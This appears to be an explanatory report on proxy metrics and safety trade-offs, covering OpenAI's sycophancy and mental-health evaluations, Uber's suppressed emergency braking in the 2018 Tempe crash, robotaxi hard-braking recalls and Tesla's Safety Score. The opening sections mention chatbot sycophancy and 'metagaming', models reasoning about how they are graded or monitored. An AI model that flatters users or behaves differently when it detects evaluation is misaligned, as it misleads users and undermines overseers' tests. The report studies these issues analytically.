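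After the rollback, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process. The safety results for ChatGPT's everyday models in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and August card for GPT-5.6 include no sycophancy score, though the company may well have run such tests internally. A statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* listed sycophancy among the areas that a later version of GPT-5.5 Instant improved. In August, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the model's answers would be more reliable and focused, and the Japanese version promises useful corrections when simply agreeing wouldn't help. Outsiders can't check either claim without published scores.

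The cards do report tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These can detect sycophancy when a user expresses a delusion, but not excessive praise for a bad business plan. Models were scoring so close to perfect on OpenAI's earlier tests that the results couldn't distinguish them. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the company introduced long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of ChatGPT's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

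The August card compares several models. GPT-5.6 Sol went to users on the Plus and Pro plans, and GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Scores from different system cards can't be read as a single trend, because OpenAI revises its tests and uses the latest version of each earlier model. For this reason, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% for self-harm in the March card but 81.6% in the August card. Within the August card, though, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in the self-harm test broke policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI found this difference statistically significant.

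OpenAI released the model anyway, because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. As in the April 2025 decision, favorable live results outweighed a warning from other tests. But this time the live experiments measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction.

The card doesn't give the size of the experiments, which affects how reassuring that is. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A trial of 1 million messages would include about 500 of these. If ChatGPT answered 1% of them badly, a tripling from 5 bad replies to 15 would probably be noticeable. In a trial of 100,000 messages, the same tripling would raise the expected number from 0.5 to 1.5, which chance could easily hide.

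OpenAI had given the same kind of explanation for a decline in GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm scores in March. In all three cards, OpenAI promises to investigate why the offline tests and live experiments differ, but their mental health results don't include an explanation. The cards also don't update the October estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or attachment, so they don't show whether those shares changed after the code red.

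OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated-conversation tests. It also describes metagaming, OpenAI's term for when models reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, which could affect any such test. OpenAI says results affected by metagaming can be treated much like results from a test the model saw in training. The company measured metagaming mainly in coding and security tasks, so its findings aren't evidence that Astra recognized the mental health simulations as tests.

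### What is known about feedback in training now

The March, May and August cards say only that the training data include information that users "provide or generate." They don't say whether thumbs-up clicks or side-by-side choices still serve as reward signals, or how much weight they have. Legal proceedings may reveal more. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has combined lawsuits into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers plan to file more.

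OpenAI also still considers user preferences when it evaluates safety features. When it tested summaries that help ChatGPT recognize risks emerging over time, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them, so the company did not have to choose between safety and approval. A safeguard that worked but that users clearly disliked would be a better test of its priorities.

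OpenAI currently uses some user feedback to test factual accuracy. It collects conversations in which users reported an error, has new models answer them again, and uses a grading model with web access to check the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the company also measured how often the model repeated the specific mistake. Users' reports determine which conversations OpenAI tests, but the answers are graded on accuracy rather than on whether users like them.

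## Uber's suppressed emergency braking and the 2018 Tempe crash

Developers of driving software have to decide how readily a car should brake. Braking hard for harmless objects makes the ride unpleasant and can cause crashes, but a car that brakes too slowly may hit someone. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in case the emergency was a false alarm.

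The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes without assigning legal blame. The report's final timings differ by up to half a second from those in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018.

### From detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 mph on a lit street at night, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a spot without a crosswalk. Radar first detected her about 350 feet ahead. After that, the system classified her using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

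| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
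| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. But whenever the type changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane, yet the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the adjacent lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

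About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency for the first time, more than four seconds after first detecting her. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more braking than Uber normally allowed. The limits were a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g) and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 meters per second cubed.

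An emergency triggered what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, the software held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when suppression began. If the danger remained after the second passed and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If such braking could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

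In Tempe, the one-second suppression of braking ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the car sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The 0.71 g limit was more than twice the 0.3 g that Arora and Li used to define hard braking, so Uber's cars could still make many stops that would count as hard braking events. The delay applied only when the software calculated that the car needed to brake harder or more abruptly than the limits allowed.

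### The two missing backups

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The NTSB did not find that Uber disabled the Volvo system to get a smoother ride.

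Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which favors its product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

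With the Volvo system off, the only backup was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her last glance up came only about a second before impact. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Uber had weakened this backup. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings. People are also poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, a problem known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Suppressing false alarms may make complacency worse, because an operator who rarely experiences sudden braking has fewer reminders that the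 car can make mistakes.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Making software less sensitive usually reduces false alarms, but the car also fails to brake for more real hazards. Suppose a fleet's software produces 1,000 braking alarms, of which 10 are real. A stricter threshold then removes 890 false alarms and 2 real ones.

Braking events fall from 1,000 to 108, and the share that are justified rises from 1% to about 7%. Passengers get a much smoother ride, but the car now fails to brake for two of the ten real hazards.

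The count of hard brakes cannot show this loss. The table compares the stricter threshold with two other changes that would produce the same count.

| | Braking events | False alarms | Real hazards braked for | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | 108 | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| Better recognition | 108 | 98 | 10 | 0 |
| Software that misses every hazard | 108 | 108 | 0 | 10 |

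An engineer who sees only 108 can't tell whether the software has become better at recognizing hazards or stopped responding to them. To find out, the engineer needs a separate record of the hazards that were present, such as from staged tests or human-reviewed recordings. Crashes would expose the problem, but slowly. If operators step in for nine out of ten missed hazards, the stricter threshold will cause an average of one crash per 5,000 original alarms.

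Uber used a delay rather than a stricter threshold, but the trade-off was similar. The delay prevented hard stops for false alarms that disappeared within a second, but it also made any braking for real hazards a second late. If the car could no longer avoid the collision by then, it did not brake hard at all.

### What braking could have achieved

After the preliminary report appeared, MIT Technology Review pointed out that investigators had not addressed whether emergency braking could have prevented the crash. The board's final analysis doesn't estimate how fast the car would have been going if it had braked fully when the software registered the emergency, but the recorded data allow a rough calculation.

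At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph. The Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 20 mph per second. If full braking had begun at once, the car would have slowed to about 23 mph, instead of 40.5 mph, by the end of the second in which Uber's system suppressed braking. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to build up evenly to full force, it would have slowed to about 26 mph.

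The car would also have taken longer to reach Herzberg. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when suppression began. Braking at 0.92 g, it would have needed about 68 feet to stop. The table shows the results if braking had started from zero at that moment.

| Braking | Speed after one second | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 40.5 mph | 39 mph |
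| As hard as Uber's limits allowed | 38 mph | 35 mph |
| Full braking after a 0.3-second build-up | 26 mph | 11 mph |
| Full braking at once | 23 mph | Stops about 5 feet short |

In the 11 mph case, the car would have reached the point of impact about half a second later, and Herzberg might have walked out of its path by then. The estimate is sensitive to small errors because the stopping distance and the available distance are nearly equal. It is broadly consistent with Volvo's simulation, in which braking began 0.2 seconds earlier.

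Removing the delay alone would have achieved much less, because the limits on jerk and deceleration and the rule against braking for unavoidable collisions would still have kept the car from braking fully. At the jerk limit of 5 meters per second cubed, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration, more than it had left. Under the rule, it would have braked less hard than even the jerk limit allowed.

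The NTSB concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable "increased the safety risks" of testing on public roads. But it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Visual Expert, a commentary website, criticizes the board for leaving the driving system itself off this list.

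The braking estimate gives that criticism some support, since a car that used its full braking might not have killed Herzberg, even with a distracted operator. However, the criticism relies on hindsight. The software had just reclassified Herzberg from an unknown object to a bicycle, and Uber's engineers knew that it sometimes raised false alarms.

### Why Uber suppressed hard braking

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, records Uber's explanation that false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers." Uber had earlier told investigators that it disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior." Erratic driving is dangerous and uncomfortable, so this wording doesn't show whether safety or comfort mattered more to Uber. The board did not report finding a comfort motive or any measure of ride quality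 that Uber used to set the delay.

The technology news site The Information reported in May 2018 that Uber had traced the crash to how it had "tuned" its software. Uber executives reportedly believed that the system was set to react less to harmless objects, such as a floating plastic bag, and one source said the tuning had gone too far. Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash* quotes the report and attributes it to two unnamed people briefed on the matter, while Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona…*, attributes it to Uber executives. Uber declined to discuss specifics.

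The passage Jalopnik quotes is about false alarms and doesn't mention comfort. It also leaves out much of what the board later found, particularly the software's repeated failure to predict Herzberg's path. If "tuning" referred to action suppression, the two accounts are compatible.

The claim about a smoother ride comes mainly from a Business Insider investigation published later in 2018, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Leaders of the self-driving unit reportedly feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride. In a November 2017 product document, engineers were asked to consider "rider-experience metrics" and to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Employees said engineers could easily make the ride smoother,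 but because the software was immature, doing so meant ignoring some of what the car detected.

Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because sudden maneuvers could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its hard braking.

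If this reporting is accurate, the number of bad experiences per ride was an optimization target for the demonstration. But the evidence doesn't show that engineers suppressed emergency braking to meet it. The two-day gap suggests a connection, but the email gives another reason for the change, and engineers could have been working on it before the product document. Neither the board nor Business Insider describes engineers adjusting the delay and checking whether bad experiences fell. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that month, so any gain in comfort would have mattered mainly for demonstrations.

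There is more direct evidence that Uber relied too heavily on another measure, miles driven without human help. According to Business Insider, Uber acknowledged in its own safety report that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives." Its self-driving unit, like its competitors, had treated more miles without human help as a sign of better software, which could discourage operators from taking control when they should. The NTSB describes a similar criticism of California's requirement that developers report disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode. A developer can reduce that number by making the software hand over control less readily, even if the car then drives with a smaller safety margin.

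### The case for suppression

Needless hard stops can injure people too, especially when another driver is following closely. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The board doesn't report how many of those 25 followed a needless stop, so these figures don't show that suppression was preventing injuries. Still, rear-end crashes later helped prompt a recall at Cruise, another robotaxi developer.

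The board accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver may be reasonable while a system is still in development and engineers expect false alarms. It objected to Uber doing so with so few other safeguards.

In the invented example, the stricter threshold prevents 890 false stops and adds two missed hazards. It reduces total harm only if a missed hazard does less than 445 times as much harm as a false stop. Suppose one false stop in 1,000 injures someone, and every missed hazard injures someone unless the operator steps in. The stricter threshold then prevents about 0.9 injuries from false stops. If operators catch nine out of ten missed hazards, the added misses cause 0.2 injuries, so suppression looks worthwhile. If operators catch none, the added misses cause two injuries. This calculation counts all injuries equally, although being hit by a car at 39 mph is usually much worse than being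 in a minor rear-end collision.

Suppression therefore depended on an attentive operator. Brad Templeton's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a 2018 commentary, argues that a developer with good operators could get away with tuning a car this way, but Templeton sees no good reason not to alert the operator to a probable obstacle. A false alert would only have made an unnecessary sound. In Tempe, though, an alert at the start of the one-second suppression period would have given a distracted operator very little time to react.

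Templeton also suggests making the threshold depend on the traffic behind. The car could brake even when it was unsure about an obstacle if no one was following, but it would need to be more certain to brake hard with another car close behind. This would make false alarms less dangerous, and the car would ignore fewer possible hazards.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then each car again carried two people and had a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

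Uber also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. The two companies decided which braking system would have priority if both were triggered. Uber's software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber ran the new software on data from the crash, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid her.

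Engineers shortened action suppression in stages, checking the effects, before removing it. The car would now brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. If the car in Tempe had begun braking when the software registered the emergency, the higher jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, under the assumptions used above and with the 0.71 g limit unchanged.

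Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased hard braking for false alarms. This measure is more informative than a total count of hard stops because it separates needless braking from necessary braking. But Uber was driving its cars much more slowly than in Tempe and had improved its predictions at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether it could have safely removed the delay at 45 mph.

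## Cruise's hard-braking recall and later robotaxi tuning

Almost five years after the Tempe crash, US regulators began investigating Cruise, a General Motors company that carried passengers without human drivers in San Francisco. Its cars had the opposite fault from the car in Tempe. They sometimes braked hard for no good reason, and other road users ran into them from behind. The investigation lasted 20 months and ended in a recall that Cruise considered unnecessary. The regulator used a deceleration threshold to identify hard braking, and it closed the case partly because hard braking had decreased.

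### Investigation PE22-014

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation on December 12, 2022, after Cruise reported three crashes. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2022), says that in each crash the Cruise car braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit it. Two people were hurt. All three cars had a human supervisor on board. NHTSA said it would assess how common such braking was and examine the "safety logic" behind it. The agency also looked into Cruise cars that had stopped and become stuck in traffic, but found no crashes or injuries among the cases it reviewed.

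NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation on August 20, 2024, reports an analysis of 7,632 hard braking events. The agency determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes. The four that caused injuries all involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone, such as a cyclist, with no vehicle around them. A rear-end crash that would only dent a car can easily throw a rider to the ground.

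Cruise had filed the recall on August 9. It covered all 1,194 of the company's cars but didn't change how they drove, because Cruise had already replaced the faulty software by mid-May. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) explains that NHTSA asked for the recall in July so that the investigation could close. Cruise agreed but said it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It had identified eight collisions that might be related to the fault, while NHTSA attributed ten partly to Cruise's cars.

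Cruise's main argument, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), was that unexpected braking was very rare in its cars and "much lower than a human driver." The report doesn't define unexpected braking or identify the human data, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Even if the comparison is correct, it doesn't show whether the braking was dangerous. People brake hard mostly for things in front of them, which a following driver can often see too. A car that brakes because of the driver behind it gives that driver much less warning, so each such stop could be riskier than an ordinary one.

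### Why the cars braked

Cruise gave three causes for the hard braking. Sometimes the software wrongly predicted the path of someone following closely. Sometimes the follower was so close that the car's sensors became less precise. In other cases, the software braked for a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the follower, who happened to be too close at the time.

Braking for someone approaching from behind usually gives them less time to avoid the car and raises the impact speed if they hit it. Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 25 mph and a motorcyclist 30 feet behind is doing 35. If neither changes speed, the rider has about 2 seconds to move over before hitting the car at a relative speed of 10 mph. If the car brakes at 0.4 g, the rider has only 1.3 seconds and would hit it at about 21 mph. Braking makes sense if the rider is about to pass and cut in front, because slowing down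 then opens a gap. The software therefore has to predict whether the rider will cut in front or stay behind, and a wrong prediction can cause the crash it is meant to prevent.

### Better predictions or a higher threshold

Cruise wrote that its updates had improved perception (working out what is around the car), prediction (estimating where those things will go next) and planning (choosing what the car does about it). Cruise didn't say which updates addressed which cause, but such improvements can reduce needless braking without making a car less likely to brake at a given level of risk.

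Suppose that in 100 situations the software estimates a 30% chance of a collision unless the car brakes hard, and that this estimate is accurate on average. Then 30 of the situations are dangerous and 70 are harmless. If the software brakes hard whenever the risk is above 25%, it brakes in all 100. Raising the threshold to 35% would eliminate the 70 needless stops but also the 30 necessary ones, which is the trade-off described earlier for Uber.

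Suppose instead that better sensing and prediction let the software rate 70 of these situations at 2% and the other 30 at 95%. With the threshold still at 25%, the car brakes 30 times, and 28 or 29 of those stops are necessary. It misses one or two real dangers, compared with 30 under the higher threshold. Most of the needless braking is gone because the software is better at identifying harmless situations.

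Better planning can also reduce the force of a necessary stop. A car traveling at 30 mph needs to brake at about 0.6 g to stop within 50 feet, but only 0.3 g to stop within 100 feet. Braking earlier still stops the car, and it gives anyone behind more time to react. If the threshold for hard braking is 0.4 g, the gentler stop is no longer counted, and here the count falls because the driving has improved.

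### Counting braking and judging it

NHTSA initially asked Cruise for monthly mileage and two monthly counts of braking events, in a letter with a deadline of February 28, 2023. The first count covered every time the software braked at more than 0.4 g. The second covered only braking that was at least partly a response to a road user who wasn't ahead of the car, which is much closer to the suspected fault. For each 2022 event in the second count, NHTSA also requested video, the software's predicted paths, its confidence in them, and an explanation of the cause. It asked Cruise to assess how the braking had avoided collisions or made them less severe.

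Investigators could use such records to judge whether a stop was necessary. The closing summary, however, gives only the number of events, which NHTSA selected by deceleration and other thresholds "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking." The 7,632 events could include many stops for pedestrians who had stepped into the road. The summary omits the number of needless stops, the miles driven, and the period covered. NHTSA must have examined the 10 crashes more closely to decide that the cars had contributed to them, and it may have reviewed other events without publishing the results.

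A stop can be hard to judge even with a full recording. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes a crash on June 3 of that year in which a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was doing about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The Cruise software predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the car's path, and braked hard to avoid a severe frontal collision. The other vehicle went straight instead and hit the Cruise car near the rear.

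The police considered the other driver most at fault, and Cruise maintained that its car had taken the less dangerous of two options. Braking was reasonable if the software's prediction was reasonable, but it left the car in the way. Reviewers need to decide in advance whether to judge a stop by the information available to the software or by the outcome. Cruise again responded by improving the software's predictions, and it determined that the updated version would have taken a path that avoided the crash.

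NHTSA closed the 2022 investigation because of the recall and its own analysis, which included data from Cruise showing fewer hard braking incidents after the updates. As in the earlier Uber example, it's impossible to tell from the decline alone whether the cars' recognition had improved or they were missing hazards.

The timing also limits what the data could show. When Cruise first presented the reduction on February 29, 2024, its autonomous cars had been off the road since October 2023. Any figures from real driving must therefore have come from software installed before that pause, although Cruise also credited updates made during it. Insurance Journal reports that the cars returned in May with safety drivers in Phoenix. A fair comparison with earlier driving in San Francisco would need to account for different streets and traffic, and for safety drivers who might brake before the software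 did.

There is no evidence that Cruise manipulated the count or reduced it by raising the threshold at which its cars brake. The company described improvements that would lower the count without such a change, and NHTSA, which had asked for far more detailed records than it published, did not raise either concern.

Cruise could have shown that its updates preserved necessary braking by having reviewers classify random samples of hard stops from before and after the updates, without telling them which software was in use. On comparable roads, needless stops per mile should fall while necessary stops per mile stay about the same. This review would miss hazards for which the car never braked. To find those, engineers could replay recordings of situations that had required hard braking and check whether the new software still responded in time. If it did so in 200 out of 200 independent situations,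 its true failure rate in similar situations would probably be below 1.5%. Staged tests could cover hazards too rare to appear in the recordings.

In October 2023, while the braking investigation was still open, NHTSA opened another into whether the same fleet was cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions, and three caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian but failed.

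NHTSA didn't compare software versions or connect these collisions with the braking updates. It closed the investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had stopped operating and had already recalled software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* describes the crash that led to that recall, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The agency never published a finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough before they hit people.

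### Zoox's recall in 2025

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed a similar recall in March 2025. Zoox traces it to two crashes in April 2024, both involving test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it and was hit by a motorcyclist who was accelerating behind it, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly and crossed behind a Zoox car from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

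NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on the Zoox case attributes four collisions partly to the company's cars. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles. Like Cruise, Zoox had already updated the software, and it told the agency that it didn't consider the fault a safety defect, because such situations were unlikely and the crashes were not severe.

Zoox also told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred after April 28, 2024. This is more informative than a count of hard stops because it covers only braking that Zoox had already judged to be wrong. But Zoox had introduced interim containment measures the day after each crash and kept the last of them in place until November. Those measures, rather than the new software, may have prevented some recurrences. Zoox had also identified only two such events before the fix, so the absence of others means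 little unless one knows how far the cars drove.

The Las Vegas fault shows why necessary braking needs a separate check. NHTSA (2025) describes the problem as hard braking in situations such as a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. The update must have made Zoox's cars brake less hard for some cyclists, and an absence of rear-end crashes wouldn't show whether the cars still brake hard enough when a cyclist rides into their path. NHTSA closed the case after Zoox presented data showing that the updated software had resolved the incidents.

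### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive," according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal report (Bindley, 2025). He said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy streets. For example, Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

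Bindley also describes behavior that is harder to defend. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn. Another car set off out of turn at a four-way stop, then changed lanes without signaling. A pedestrian reported that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he passed in front of it. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific violations but acknowledged that the cars' decisions involve trade-offs. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said Waymo had been clear that it didn't intend its cars to bend the rules.

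These incidents don't show how often the cars now break rules or whether the new driving style has caused any crashes. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes doesn't settle the second question either, because the cumulative record combines miles driven before and after the change. Waymo also didn't say what it measured when it tuned the cars, so there is no evidence that it was trying to improve rider ratings or reduce hard braking.

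One passenger's account suggests why rider approval would be a poor check on this kind of tuning. Jennifer Jeffries told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, but now takes them there without hesitation. She also said the cars sometimes pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, close enough to startle her. She might report higher satisfaction in a survey even if the car's safety margin had shrunk.

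### Investigations in 2026

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, a robotaxi start-up that offers rides through Uber in Dallas, after its cars changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid vehicles or objects in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists "assertiveness" among the subjects of the investigation. *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes the agency as saying this behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence."

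The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury, all in cars with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride responded that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance.

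Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) attributes the fault to software that could make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence." A count of hard-braking events could have missed much of this. The report doesn't describe a deliberate choice to sacrifice caution for smoother or faster driving.

Waymo has also faced new scrutiny in 2026, over specific failures rather than its driving style. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, NHTSA began checking whether an earlier software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, because reports of such incidents had continued (International Business Times, 2026, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*).

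Unlike hard braking in the Cruise investigation, which could be right or wrong, illegally passing a stopped school bus is always an error, so each confirmed incident in the school bus inquiry counts against the fix. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. The fix therefore didn't end the problem. The incidents don't establish that the rate stayed the same, however, since nearly a year of driving had passed and greater attention may have produced more reports.

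## Tesla's Safety Score for human drivers

Tesla introduced its Safety Score in September 2021 to try to change how people drive, whereas Uber, Cruise and Zoox tuned their software. The car records hard braking and several other habits, and Tesla converts the record into a score from 0 to 100, which owners can raise only by driving differently.

### What a high score was worth

Tesla first used the score to decide who could test Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes on its own but needs a driver ready to take over. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*, owners applied by pressing a button in the car. Tesla then collected their previous 30 days of driving data and scored them for at least another seven days.

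Some applicants had already paid up to $10,000 for the software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that drivers with a score of 100 would probably get it first, then those with 99, then 98, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. Losing even one point could therefore delay a driver's access, and under the formula of the time, a hard-braking figure of just 0.5% lowered the score by about one point.

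Tesla later opened the software to more people, according to InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You*, and the score now matters mainly for insurance. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*, customers on the latest version pay a monthly premium that depends on their score. Teslarati reports that California is an exception because its privacy laws prohibit insurers from using real-time driving data to set premiums.

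Tesla's *Safety Score* describes the score as both an estimate of how likely a driver is to have a collision and a way to encourage safer driving. Tesla therefore uses the same number as a measure and an optimization target.

### What the car records

The current version, 3.0, has seven inputs. The definitions below come from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, which describes version 2.2. Tesla has since changed how it weights late-night hours.

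| Input | Definition | Multiplier in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Time slowing at more than 0.3 g, as a percentage of time slowing at more than 0.1 g | 1.2590 |
| Aggressive turning | Time with sideways acceleration above 0.4 g, as a percentage of time above 0.2 g | 1.0078 |
| Unsafe following | Time less than 1 second behind the vehicle ahead, as a percentage of time less than 3 seconds behind, at 50 mph or more | 1.0019 |
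| Excessive speeding | Percentage of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than a nearby vehicle ahead that is going over 25 mph | 1.0398 |
| Late-night driving | Percentage of driving time between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., with some hours weighted more than others | 1.0301 |
| Forced disengagement | 1 if the car shut off FSD or Autosteer (automatic steering) after three warnings to an inattentive driver, otherwise 0 | 1.1810 |
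| Unbuckled driving | Percentage of time above 10 mph without the driver's seat belt fastened | 1.0110 |

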